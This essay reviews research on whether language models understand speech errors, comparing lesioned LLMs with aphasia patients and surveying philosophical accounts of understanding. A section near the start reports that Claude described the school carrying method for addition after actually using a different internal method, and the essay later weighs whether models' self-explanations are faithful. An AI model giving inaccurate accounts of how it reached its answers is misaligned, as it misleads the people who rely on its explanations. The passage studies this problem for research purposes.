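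Even if BERT's layers processed language in a perfectly regular order, that order wouldn't match the stages of speaking. A speaker starts with a message and ends with sounds, whereas BERT goes from word classes towards meaning, which is closer to how a reader would proceed. An early layer that detects the error in "The cat meow" therefore provides evidence about how the model processes the sentence, but not about the level at which the speaker failed. Experiments that damage selected layers compare models with patients more directly.

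### Carrying the one and adding an -s

Anthropic's study of addition, mentioned at the start, provides the clearest example of a model describing the textbook method after using a different one. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with an exact last digit.

Suppose, for illustration, that the estimate narrows the sum to the ten numbers from 88 to 97. The last digit is 5, because 6 + 9 ends in 5. Only 95 fits both conditions, so the model can reach the answer without carrying a 1 from the units to the tens.

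Claude claimed to have used a different method, the one taught in school, where 6 + 9 is 15, so you write 5 and carry 1, and then 3 + 5 + 1 is 9. We can't tell from the answer which method produced it, and we might not be able to tell from a wrong answer either. If the rough estimate had been 78 to 87, Claude would have answered 85, which is also what a pupil gets by forgetting to carry the 1. A teacher who blamed a forgotten carry would be wrong about the cause, just as a model can be wrong about the source of "mat".

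A model could likewise give a textbook rule for a correction it had made in some other way. Nobody appears to have tested this by comparing the mechanism behind a correction with the model's explanation of it. Kim and Lee's study comes closest, but they asked about the sound of an invented noun, not about why the model had chosen "an".

Models' explanations might match their internal computation better for grammar than they did for addition. Pythia's agreement circuit does roughly what the textbook rule describes, so a larger model with a similar circuit could describe its own computation accurately by giving that rule. The match could also be a coincidence, if the model had taken the explanation from textbooks.

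Researchers could separate these cases in an open model that can explain its corrections. They would block the path that carries the subject's number to the verb, choose sentences that the model still corrects by another route, and ask for an explanation again. If the new explanation still described matching the verb to its subject, it would not depend on how the model made the correction.

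## What damaged language models show about processing levels

Several teams have recently damaged parts of language models and classified the resulting errors the way neurologists classify those of people with aphasia. If damage produces similar patterns of errors in models and people, models may have similar processing levels, and a model that attributes an error to one of these levels might be drawing on a similar level of its own.

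The evidence is mixed. One damaged model can match most patients' rates of each kind of naming error, but it makes far too few formal errors, such as "mat" for "cat". In longer texts, damaged models show the same symptoms as patients but in different combinations.

### The logic of lesion experiments

If damaging one part of a model ruins its grammar but not its word choice, and damaging another part does the reverse, the pattern is called a double dissociation. It is good evidence that the two abilities depend on at least partly different components. Finding only the first result would be much weaker evidence, because grammar might be more fragile and so be the first ability impaired by any damage.

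Researchers have far more control over lesions in models than in patients. They can choose exactly where to damage a model, try thousands of variations and then restore it. Some set weights to zero, while others add noise, overwrite weights with random numbers or switch off attention heads.

The main hazard is that damage can put a model into states that never occur in normal use. Each layer has learned to work with the kind of input that earlier layers usually produce. When damage changes that input drastically, the resulting errors may reveal little about what the damaged part normally does.

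Roll and colleagues therefore treat their lesions as a stress test, not as a measure of each component's normal function. They also repeated some lesions by replacing weights with their average value instead of zero, and the results were similar. This makes the results less likely to depend on the use of zeros, but a layer full of average weights also never occurred in training.

Researchers also need to compare a targeted lesion with random damage of the same size. Almost any large lesion makes language worse, so a drop in grammar scores means little unless random damage causes a smaller drop.

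### Matching patients' error profiles

In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (July 2026), Yang, Guan and colleagues tried to match 278 people with aphasia one by one. They gave LLaVA 1.6, a model that accepts images, the 175 pictures of the Philadelphia Naming Test. The intact model named 158 correctly. The researchers dropped the other 17 and scaled the results up to 175.

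They damaged one of the model's 40 language layers at a time and left the part that processes images intact. Within the layer they chose between 10% and 100% of the units at random and changed every weight w attached to them:

new w = w × (1 + ε)

Here ε is a random number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0. This damage is severe, since about 18% of the affected weights change sign even at the lowest standard deviation, and about 31% do at the highest. Surprisingly, the model still named 96.5% of the pictures correctly at the mildest combination of settings, compared with 0.6% at the harshest.

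The combinations of layer, proportion and noise level gave 4,000 settings. The researchers ran each with 50 random seeds, which determined the units chosen and the noise added, producing 200,000 damaged models. A classifier then sorted the responses into seven categories, one of which combined nonword errors and neologisms. It agreed well with speech-language pathologists (kappa = 0.87).

For 97.8% of the patients, at least one of the 200,000 damaged models matched closely enough in six or more of the seven categories. The share fell to 55.8% when the researchers kept each patient's best setting and took the median result over the 50 seeds. Five damaged models drawn at random included a close enough match for 35% of the patients.

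The criterion for a match was also generous. It allowed for the natural variation between two tests of the same person, which was about 16 responses for correct answers and 23 for neologisms. The patients produced only 14 neologisms on average, so a model that produced none would have matched the average patient in that category.

Formal errors were the clear exception. They made up about 12% of the patients' responses, and about 38% among patients for whom they were the most common error. In the model, they reached 8.4% at the most susceptible layer. Six patients had no match in six or more categories, and four of these made mostly formal errors.

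The study gives "Pair" for a picture of a pear as one example of a formal error. This counts as an error only because the model writes its answers. A patient who said the word aloud would have named the picture correctly, because "pair" and "pear" sound the same.

Different kinds of damage can produce similar error profiles, so a match between a model and a patient does not show that their errors have the same cause. For one patient, the best match came from damaging 30% of the units in layer 34, but damaging 10% of the units in layer 10, with less noise, also reproduced the profile within the tolerance. Yang and colleagues therefore claim only that the outputs correspond, and say this does not imply that the mechanisms do.

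### Comparing errors picture by picture

Two speakers can have the same error profile but make their errors on different words. Suppose a patient and a model are each shown pictures of a cat and some peas. The patient calls the cat "dog" and names the peas correctly, while the model names the cat correctly and calls the peas "corn". Each has one correct answer and one semantic error.

In November 2026, a team including some of the same researchers compared the errors picture by picture in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't*. They used 165,375 responses from 88 patients, most of whom had taken the test many times, and about 37 million from damaged versions of LLaVA. For each response category, they calculated how often each picture produced that kind of response in patients and in the model. They compared the two sets of rates using Spearman's ρ, which is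 1 if both rank the pictures in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

The predictions followed from the model's design. LLaVA chooses among words, so it should resemble patients in errors that arise from word choice. It should not resemble them in formal errors or neologisms, because it writes tokens and never assembles speech sounds. There was no clear prediction for nonword errors and missing responses.

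| Response | Predicted to match? | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | 0.50 |
| Unrelated error | Yes | 0.44 |
| No response | Unclear | 0.42 |
| Mixed error | Yes | 0.41 |
| Nonword error | Unclear | 0.35 |
| Semantic error | Yes | 0.32 |
| Formal error | No | 0.11 |
| Neologism | No | 0.08 |

All six clear predictions were correct. Of the eight correlations, all but those for formal errors and neologisms were statistically significant. The agreement on correct answers came mostly from the damage, since the intact model's ρ was only 0.13.

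However, the contrast between semantic and formal errors is less sharp than the labels "significant" and "not significant" suggest. The 95% confidence intervals for ρ overlap, running from 0.17 to 0.46 for semantic errors and from about −0.04 to 0.26 for formal errors. When the researchers damaged only layer 19, ρ for formal errors rose to 0.27. A value that high would occur by chance in about 1 in 3,000 cases, or about 1 in 80 after allowing for the choice of the best of 40 layers. This result does not fit the study's description of ρ for formal errors as staying near zero across all layers.

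### Does the missing stage explain the missing errors?

The researchers already knew from LLaVA's design that it has no stage for assembling sounds, so their inference is about people. If a system that only chooses words resembles patients in every kind of error except those that depend on sound, then people probably have a separate stage for sounds. This argument would avoid the circularity of the two-step model, whose designers built the two stages into it.

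The nonword errors are a problem for this argument. In the two-step model, a speaker who says "dat" for "cat" has failed to assemble the sounds, so a model without that stage should not resemble patients on these errors. Yet ρ for nonword errors was 0.35, slightly higher than for semantic errors. The researchers conclude that a word's vulnerability to nonword errors depends on how hard it is to retrieve, while its vulnerability to formal errors depends on which words sound like it. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. If the nonword errors had not matched, that would have looked like further evidence that the model lacks the stage.

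They also suggest that patients and the model produce nonwords for different reasons, and that the same pictures elicit them only because some pictures are hard for both. "Stethoscope" and "microscope", for example, were among the hardest for both. But this explanation could apply to the semantic errors too. Any two English speakers will probably find "stethoscope" harder than "key" and make more errors of most kinds on it. A better test would compare only the failed attempts and check whether patients and the model respond with related words to the same pictures.

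The available evidence on this point is unfavourable. For 117 of the 175 pictures, giving no answer was the most common failure for both patients and the model. When missing answers are excluded, the patients' most common type of error did not match the model's on any picture. The researchers attribute this to the missing stage, since patients often produced nonwords where the model usually gave no answer. That does not explain pictures such as the slippers, where patients mostly made semantic errors and the model mostly made mixed ones.

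Misclassification could also have hidden a real match in formal errors. The July study used the same model, range of damage and classifier, and its researchers later rescored the responses with the naming test's own criterion for similar sound. Only 63% of the responses that the classifier had labelled formal errors were real words that sounded like the target. At least 15% of the responses it had labelled neologisms were nonwords that did sound like the target, which belong in a different category. The November study found that randomly mislabelling 15% of the model's responses left its pattern unchanged, but adding errors can't show whether correcting the existing ones would change it.

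The rescoring also led the July team to a different view of the model. They attribute the shortage of formal errors to "a constraint on lexical retrieval rather than an absence of phonemic structure". On their account, the model can produce strings that sound like the target, but it rarely produces a real word that does because it doesn't store words by sound. About 2.7% of all responses were nonwords that kept at least half of the target's speech sounds, twice the share of genuine formal errors. The model could produce such strings without a stage for sounds, for example by writing the first piece of a word correctly and the next piece wrongly.

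The most serious problem is that the pattern did not hold when the software changed. To test four smaller models, the November team wrote a second program for damaging models and recording their answers. Only one or two of the eight categories matched in each smaller model, but the original LLaVA matched just as few when the team ran it through the second program. The original result was almost identical across 50 random seeds, so chance does not explain the difference. Something about how the researchers ran the model must matter, and until they know what, the six matches are weak evidence about how people speak.

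In the study, the correlation between a patient's score on the Western Aphasia Battery and the quality of the best match was −0.75. Higher scores mean milder aphasia, so the severe patients were the easiest to match. This contradicts the study's text, which describes them as the hardest to match because they make more sound errors.

Word length provides better evidence that the stage is missing. Patients made more nonword errors on longer words, as expected if each additional sound is another chance for error, but the model's rate of nonword errors did not rise with length. The researchers also propose testing this directly by adding a component trained on speech and seeing whether patient-like formal errors appear.

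### The same symptoms in different mixtures

Roll and colleagues tested longer responses than those in picture naming, using five text models with about 1 billion parameters each. They set between 25% and 100% of the weights in one component of one layer to zero and had the models answer questions from the Text Aphasia Battery. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated symptoms in 112,426 responses and in 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, 5,000 of them from people with aphasia.

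Every symptom on the list appeared in the damaged models, but the proportions were very different.

| Symptom | AphasiaBank texts | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Word-finding trouble | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off-topic remarks | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Some of these differences have simple explanations. A model has to produce a next token and has no obvious equivalent of pausing to search for a word. The researchers also had the models always choose the most probable token, which makes them more likely to repeat a sentence such as "The boy is pushing the girl" over and over. They acknowledge that the rate of repetition depends on this choice.

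The difference in how symptoms combine is harder to dismiss. Patients' symptoms tend to come in groups. Roll and colleagues measured this with φ, a correlation for pairs of yes-or-no features, using texts that speech-language pathologists had rated. In the human texts, 33 pairs of symptoms had a φ above 0.2, compared with three pairs in the models' texts. None of the 255 model texts fitted the template for a classical type of aphasia, whereas 50 of the 306 human texts did.

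Lesions in the feed-forward parts led to more vague or off-topic text, while lesions in the attention parts led to relatively more trouble with fluency and sound. But the differences were small. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of responses after feed-forward lesions and in 56.8% after attention lesions.

The effect of where the damage occurs looks more like human processing levels. Missing endings and function words peaked after damage to the earliest layers, and several problems with meaning peaked after damage in the first half of the model. Sound errors and false starts peaked after damage about 60% of the way through. Speakers similarly settle the meaning and grammar of a sentence before its sounds. Roll and colleagues speculate that later layers handle the details of output because they are closer to it.

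Neologisms peaked with damage to the first half of the small text models, but in LLaVA they came mainly from damage to layers 28 to 39, near the end. The tasks, models and kinds of damage all differed, so neither result refutes the other, but they do not support a general rule about which layers produce neologisms when damaged. Researchers therefore cannot assume that the layer where damage produces neologisms in one model corresponds to a level of human speech.

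The findings may not extend to larger models either. In a model with 7 billion parameters, removing a component from a single layer caused no detectable symptoms. The team had to damage several layers at once to see an effect.

### Looking for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia

Other teams have tried to produce particular types of aphasia. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, used OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 16 layers contains 64 small networks called experts and uses only eight of them for each token. If some experts specialise in grammar and others in meaning, damaging each group separately might produce something like Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia.

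The researchers overwrote one expert at a time with random weights and measured the effect on a test of grammar and a test of meaning. For 1,020 of the 1,024 experts, this lowered the grammar score at least slightly, which suggests that grammar is spread across almost the whole model. Damaging the 10% of experts that mattered most for grammar reduced accuracy on the grammar test from 75% to 57%, where guessing would give 50%. Damaging the 10% that mattered most for meaning reduced the meaning score from 0.57 to 0.11. The researchers report the effect of each larger lesion only on the ability it targeted, so the results do not establish a double dissociation.

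The resemblance to patients rests partly on sample answers. When asked how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, the model with damaged grammar experts repeated the adjective "classic" five times. A patient with Broca's aphasia had said "The the bread. Jams. Peanut butter." Both answers contain repetition, but the patient named the ingredients in short fragments.

The team also retrained the undamaged experts to simulate therapy. Training on everyday dialogues raised grammar accuracy from 57% to 65%. Training on sentence pairs like those in the grammar test raised it to 99%, well above the original 75%, which looks more like learning the test than recovering a lost ability.

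In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used patients' speech to choose which components to damage. They trained OLMoE and OLMo, a similar model without experts, on transcripts of either Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, and identified the components that contributed most to learning each. They then damaged up to 2% of these components in the original models. A weakness of this method is that damaging a component that helps a model learn to imitate Broca's aphasia would not necessarily cause that aphasia.

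The researchers measured the damage with a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery. Targeted lesions lowered the score more than random lesions of the same size, so the selected components matter for language. As the damage grew, the scores after Broca and Wernicke lesions converged in OLMo but diverged in OLMoE, where Wernicke lesions did more harm. The researchers take this as a sign that expert modules separate the two types better.

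But this battery's overall score measures only severity, so it can't show whether two lesions cause different types of aphasia. The study's sample answers don't settle this either. Asked "How are you today?", OLMoE with a Broca lesion answered "Yes", which is odd but hardly specific to Broca's aphasia.

### Searching until the classifier says "Broca"

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, from October 2026, reports the most successful attempt to produce specific types of aphasic speech. The researchers noticed that earlier methods often produced text that experts recognised as machine failure, such as stray brackets or endless loops. They therefore added a class for "model scrambles" to their classifier of aphasic speech and used the classifier to guide the search for lesions.

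The search program first switches off each attention head in turn and ranks the heads by how strongly the resulting answer resembles the target type. It then switches off more and more heads from the top of the list until the classifier gives the target a probability above 0.5. Finally, it restores every head that did not need to be switched off.

This worked in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and target, and in 54 of 66 after the researchers added four newer models. Searches guided by the statistics of patients' transcripts succeeded in at most 10 of the 42. In one case, switching off 101 attention heads reduced a fluent retelling of Cinderella to "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me", although the model still generated the claim that it knew the story. Experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the damaged models' answers.

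However, the method searches for a lesion that makes one particular answer look like Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. A patient with Broca's aphasia has it whatever the topic of conversation. When the researchers gave the damaged models new prompts, the intended type appeared in only 1 of 184 answers. The models still had language problems, with a median of 4 out of 15 short questions right, compared with 8.5 before the damage. The lesions therefore cause a general impairment, while the specific type of aphasia is mostly limited to the answer used to guide the search.

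The lesions for the two types also overlapped heavily. For the same model and task, the Broca and Wernicke lesions shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, and the total overlap was three times what chance would produce. When removing a head made an answer look more like Broca's aphasia, it usually made the answer look more like Wernicke's too, which is close to the opposite of a double dissociation.

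The effects were also fragile. Restoring one head usually ended the aphasia-like answer, but 80% of the new answers were scrambled and only 13% resembled healthy speech. If the lesion had disabled a grammar component, we would expect restoring part of it to bring back some of the grammar.

### Imitating aphasia without damage

The same researchers also produced aphasia-like speech in intact models by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's activations while it writes. They had each model read transcripts from patients and from healthy speakers, and subtracted the average activations:

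v = mean activation for patients − mean activation for healthy speakers

Adding a multiple of the vector v for Broca's aphasia at one layer produced an answer that the classifier labelled Broca's in all 11 models on both tasks. Doing the same for Wernicke's aphasia produced an answer labelled Wernicke's in 12 of the 22 combinations of model and task.

Steering carried over to new prompts, but the lesions did not. Two experts labelled the answers, and at least one of them recognised Broca's aphasia in 44 of 76 answers steered towards it and in 13 of 77 steered towards Wernicke's. At least one recognised Wernicke's aphasia in 44 of 77 answers steered towards it and in 9 of 76 steered towards Broca's. But the patterns for the two types were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.90, so most of each seems to represent aphasic speech in general.

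Steering is good evidence that models represent the difference between the two types in some form, but it doesn't show that they have the processing levels that fail in patients. A model that has learned what halting or empty speech looks like could reproduce it without those levels. The patterns used for steering came from patients' words, so they may represent the style of the transcripts rather than any cause of the errors.

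### Human-like levels or human labels

These results can be read in two ways. One is that any system that learns language well tends to divide processing into similar levels, so damage has similar effects in people and models. The other is that models are organised differently from people, and researchers describe their failures in clinical terms because those are the terms available. Much of the disagreement comes from studies using different criteria for whether a model's errors match those of people with aphasia.

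| What has to match | Result |
|---|---|
| The type of aphasia in one answer | The search succeeded in 38 of 42 cases |
| The type of aphasia across new prompts | 1 of 184 answers |
| The profile of naming errors | 97.8% of patients at the best seed, 55.8% at the median |
| The pictures that produce each response | Six of eight categories, but only with one of two programs |
| The most common error on each picture | No matches apart from missing responses |
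| The combination of symptoms in a text | None of 255 model texts fitted a classical type |

The lenient measures favour the first reading. A type is a coarse label, so a search through many possible lesions is likely to find one that matches it. A profile is harder to match, but it contains only seven numbers and doesn't record which words went wrong. The more detail a measure captures about individual errors or how symptoms combine, the less the models resemble patients.

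The strongest evidence that language models have human-like processing levels comes from word choice. An intact model and a healthy speaker both have to select one word from several related ones, and mild damage makes both more likely to select the wrong one, such as "corn" for "peas". This similarity could be real even if the rest of the system is organised differently. But it is weak evidence that models and people share a sequence of levels, and the lesion studies have not shown that damage to one level in a model leaves the others intact.

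Roll and colleagues argue that if aphasia followed from the structure of language itself, any damaged system that had learned the language should show similar patterns. Their models did not, which they take to suggest that human symptoms owe much to how people learn and process language. This is plausible, but the small models they tested may also differ from people simply because they model language poorly.

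### Explaining a failure that the model can't have

None of these studies asked a model to explain an error, but their results affect how to interpret such explanations, particularly explanations of sound errors.

A text model can be right that a patient who says "dat" for "cat" assembled the sounds wrongly, even if the model has no stage for assembling sounds. An examiner should therefore not reject the explanation because of the model's design, or take a correct explanation as a sign that the model has such a stage.

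Damaged models are useful for testing self-explanations because researchers know exactly what they changed, whereas they can never know exactly what caused a patient's slip. If researchers added noise to a layer of LLaVA, it might write "Pair" for a picture of a pear and explain, "I chose the right word but mixed up its sounds". That explanation would fit many human errors, but it would be false of the model because the noise caused the error.

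Lesions could also help to show what a model's diagnoses depend on. Researchers could damage the components that a model uses to choose words, then ask it to explain patients' errors of word choice and of grammar. If only its explanations of word choice became worse, the model might be using those same components to diagnose patients' errors. If both kinds of explanation stayed accurate while its own word choice failed, it would more likely be using what it had learned about aphasia. The researchers would need to check that the damaged model could still write coherent explanations in general, since a general loss of language would make every diagnosis look worse.

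## When a correct explanation counts as understanding

If a model explains the errors of people with aphasia as well as a specialist would, people who accept that result could still disagree about whether the model understands the errors, because they mean different things by "understands". Comparing its explanations with aphasia taxonomies could show that the model has a usable theory of how speakers err, but not that it knows how it makes its own corrections or that it processes language as people do.

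### Three claims in one sentence

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) recommends that anyone who says a system understands something specify the system, what it understands and what "understands" means. When a model changes "The mat meows" to "The cat meows", saying that it understands the error can mean at least three things.

- Theory of errors: the model has a usable theory of how speakers go wrong and can apply it to new errors.
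- Self-knowledge: the model knows how it arrived at its own correction.
- Human-like processing: the model handles language in the way that people do.

Each claim can be true without the other two.

| Example | Theory of errors | Self-knowledge | Human-like processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that diagnoses patients' errors well but misreports how it makes corrections | Yes | No | No |
| A program that replaces words from a fixed list and prints the entry it used | No | Yes | No |
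| A four-year-old who hears "dat", says "cat" and can't explain why | No | No | Yes |

The program has self-knowledge only in the weak sense that its reports about itself are reliably true. Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that introspection requires a subject that persists over time, and that current language models have none. She adds that a model bases its self-reports on text that could equally support a judgement about another system, whereas a person who feels a pain can't be wrong about whose pain it is. These are good reasons not to call a model's reports introspection. But a teacher who asks why the model replaced "mat" mainly needs a true answer, and this weak self-knowledge is enough to give one.

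### Are right answers enough?

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, gave the best-known argument that running a program can't be enough for understanding. He imagined himself alone in a locked room. People outside pass him messages in Chinese, which he can't read, and he follows a rule book in English to work out which Chinese symbols to pass back. In following the rules he is running a program, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese.

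The rule book in Searle's Chinese room could also cover aphasia. Searle might then write the Chinese for "This speaker chose the right word but got the first sound wrong" without knowing that the message was about speech.

A common response, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists as the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the system and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and become the whole system, but still not understand a word. His critics can reply that he would then be running a second system, whose understanding he did not share. They disagree about whether the person who carries out the steps must share any understanding the steps produce. It isn't obvious that he must, since no single neuron understands English.

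Searle's argument is about whether the symbols mean anything to the system that uses them. Whether or not he is right, a therapist could rely on diagnoses from his Chinese room if they were accurate.

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued more directly that internal processing matters. He claimed that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation and still differ in intelligence because they process information differently. His example is a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything anyone could say in a conversation of limited length. It passes any test of that length, but it only looks up answers that its programmers worked out in advance.

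Nobody could build Block's lookup machine for diagnosing aphasia. The Philadelphia Naming Test has 175 pictures, and if each response falls into one of six types, there are 6¹⁷⁵, or about 10¹³⁶, possible records for a single patient. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle, so this doesn't refute it. But a real model that correctly diagnoses patients it has never encountered can't be looking up their complete records. Stored answers also can't explain success on unsolved problems. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, though the article treats the question of what such models are doing when they "reason" as unsettled.

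One reply to Block is that understanding simply consists in flexible success on new cases. Chen and colleagues call this an ability-based account, and contrast it with model-based accounts, on which understanding depends on what a system has inside. They compare two programs that predict how far an object falls. One stores a table of measured distances, and the other calculates

d = ½ × g × t²

where d is the distance, g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. In their example the table does better on a test, with 83% correct against 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. But if the table contains only whole seconds, it has no answer for 1.5 seconds. The formula gives 0.5 × 9.8 × 1.5², or about 11 metres. Supporters of both accounts can therefore prefer the formula, either because it handles new cases or because it represents how distance depends on time.

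A model that has read about "mat" for "cat" should be able to classify "sandal" for "candle". It should also be able to explain how its diagnosis of "mat" would change if the patient had been looking at a rug.

A wrong theory can still predict new cases correctly. In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026), an AI system had to discover the laws of simulated universes. In five universes with an unusual law of drag, its predictions passed the test every time, but it found the correct exponent only once. In five with altered gravity, it found roughly the right exponent four times but passed the long-range prediction test only once. The samples are tiny, but they show that a system can have either good predictions or a correct explanation without the other. A model could similarly predict most of a patient's errors while being wrong about which processing level had failed.

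### Defining a concept and misapplying it

A model can also state a theory correctly and fail to use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes this failure. In its first example, GPT-4o correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, fails to complete a poem in that scheme, and then recognises that its own words don't rhyme.

They describe an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for instance, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A small set of questions S can therefore be enough to test a person:

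if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

This holds for every f that a person might have, but a model might misunderstand the concept in a way that no person would. It could then answer everything in S correctly and still have the wrong f. An examination written for student clinicians might have the same weakness when it is used to test models. A student who can define a formal error can usually recognise one, but nobody can assume this of a model.

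Mancoridis and colleagues had seven models define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then gave the models three kinds of task that required using the concepts, and counted failures only where the model's definition had been correct.

| Task | Example | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | About 28% |
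| Generate | Construct a game in which a given player has a dominant strategy | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a part missing | 40% |

The study gives the classification rate as 0.55, because it doubles the figure so that 1 corresponds to guessing.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study by Mancoridis and colleagues has no human baseline. Both points are fair. The researchers argue that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they didn't give people the same tasks. They did try first requiring correct classifications as well as a correct definition, and found only modest gains. However, they then counted a concept as understood only if the model answered ten more questions correctly. A model with a 90% chance of getting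 each question right would pass that test for only about 35% of concepts (0.9¹⁰).

The models also produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judged what they had produced. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.61, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. But greater consistency did not always mean fewer errors. R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, compared with 36% for the less consistent DeepSeek-V3.

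All seven models tested are out of date, and no published study appears to have repeated these tests on later ones. The rates are therefore evidence that models can have this problem, but not that current models have it to the same degree.

Related evidence comes from medicine, where *From Mutation to Medication* (2026) tested whether models endorse a treatment when a genetic finding predicts that it won't work. GPT-5 stated the finding in about three quarters of cases and endorsed the treatment in 8.0% of those. When it said it didn't know of such a finding, it endorsed the treatment in 31.0%. Its knowledge seems to have influenced its advice, though not always. GPT-4o, in contrast, endorsed treatments more often when it had stated the reason against them. But GPT-5 gave unqualified strong recommendations for such treatments in 11.9% of all cases, compared with 5.8% for GPT-4o, so connecting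 knowledge with advice did not by itself make the advice safer. GPT-5 is no longer a current model either.

The same tasks would work for aphasic errors. If someone says the nonword "dat" for "cat", a model that can define a formal error should be able to change "dat" into one. "Hat" would be correct, but "bat" would be a mixed error because bats are animals too. A model that knew only the definition could easily miss the difference.

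### Signs of understanding inside a model

Looking inside a model could help show whether it has a theory of errors or a collection of shortcuts. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) treat understanding as seeing connections and distinguish three kinds of understanding, each with its own evidence inside the model. Nobody appears to have looked for all three in a model that diagnoses speech errors, but what researchers would have to find is fairly clear.

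Conceptual understanding connects the different forms in which one thing appears. One example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge. It responds to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions in several languages, and it responds most strongly only when the bridge is involved. It also affects what the model does. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its own physical form, Claude said it was the bridge.

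A feature for formal errors would have to pass the same tests. It should respond to "mat" for "cat" and, in Spanish, to "masa" ("dough") for "casa" ("house"), but not to "dog" for "cat" or to rhymes in a poem. Strengthening it should make the model more likely to diagnose a formal error. The steering patterns for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia had effects of this kind, but they were so similar that they would probably fail the test of responding to only one thing.

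Beckmann and Queloz use the term "state-of-the-world understanding" for connecting concepts into facts and keeping track of changes. They cite Othello-GPT, a small model that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Researchers could read the state of every square from its activations with near-perfect accuracy. When they altered this internal board, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. A model that diagnoses patients might keep and update a record of each patient's errors. If researchers changed the record from many nonword errors to many semantic errors, the model should become less confident that the patient's next "mat" came from a failure to assemble sounds.

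Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with the rule behind them. One small model learned addition on a circle of 113 numbers, where 55 + 71 = 13 because the count returns to 0 after 112. At first it memorised the training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, it got nearly all the new ones right. Researchers found a compact circuit in it that represents each number as a rotation and adds the angles.

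The equivalent for speech errors would be one procedure that compares a response with its target and weighs the possible sources of the error. It should attribute "tie" for "pie" mainly to a mistake in the sounds, and "otter" for "octopus" mainly to a mistake in word choice, even if the model had never read about either error.

Even a model with such a circuit might not always use it. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel, from memorised text to general rules. For example, researchers found a circuit that correctly handles the form of a logical argument, but mechanisms that respond to the plausibility of the statements can override it. A model might likewise have a good procedure for diagnosing "mat" and still attribute the error to word choice because the prompt mentions Wernicke's aphasia. Good average scores would not show how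 often this happens.

These criteria won't convince everyone. Searle could say that a circuit is only another way of following rules. A more specific doubt is that researchers may read a concept into a model that doesn't use it. As Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge, a climate model contains jet streams in the sense that an expert could find them in its calculations, but nobody would say that it understands them. Researchers can answer this doubt well by changing the internal pattern and observing the effect.

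None of these findings would show human-like processing. Even Beckmann and Queloz's best example of principled understanding is a circuit that adds numbers by rotating them around a circle, a method few people use.

### Does understanding language require a body?

Portillo López argues that models can't achieve a deep understanding of language because they have no body or lived experience. He cites a study in which people and more than 350 AI models judged three-second videos of social situations, and no model was as accurate as the people. This is weak support, because the models could have done badly for many reasons other than lacking a body, and later models might do better.

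The argument is stronger as a claim about meaning. Chen and colleagues describe the view that a system understands something only if it has the right causal connection to it. An image classifier's label "class 949" is about strawberries because the training pictures for that label showed strawberries. A text model is connected to cats through the people who wrote about them. Critics reply that this connection is too indirect, and that a system needs senses and a body, or an intention to communicate.

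Cameras and robot arms would connect a model more directly to the world. Searle also considered this response and rejected it because a camera would only send more symbols into the room. His argument therefore supports the objection about bodies less than it may seem to. It implies that adding a body to a program would not be enough for understanding, and if the argument is wrong, the program might not need a body.

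Anyone who raises this objection also has to explain why the missing experience matters for diagnosing errors. A person with aphasia knows what it is like to search for "cat" and find "mat". Most clinicians have never had aphasia, but they can still diagnose it. They do know what it is like to move their tongue and to briefly forget a word, and this may help. If so, models should do worse than clinicians mainly on errors of sound and articulation, and less so on errors of grammar. Researchers could test this by giving both the same transcripts. If models did much worse on sound errors, that would support the objection, although the cause might also be how models split text into tokens.

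### A fair human standard

Chen and colleagues cite the philosopher Cameron Buckner's warning that researchers often compare AI with an idealised human. This is a particular risk with self-knowledge, because people often misreport the causes of their own behaviour.

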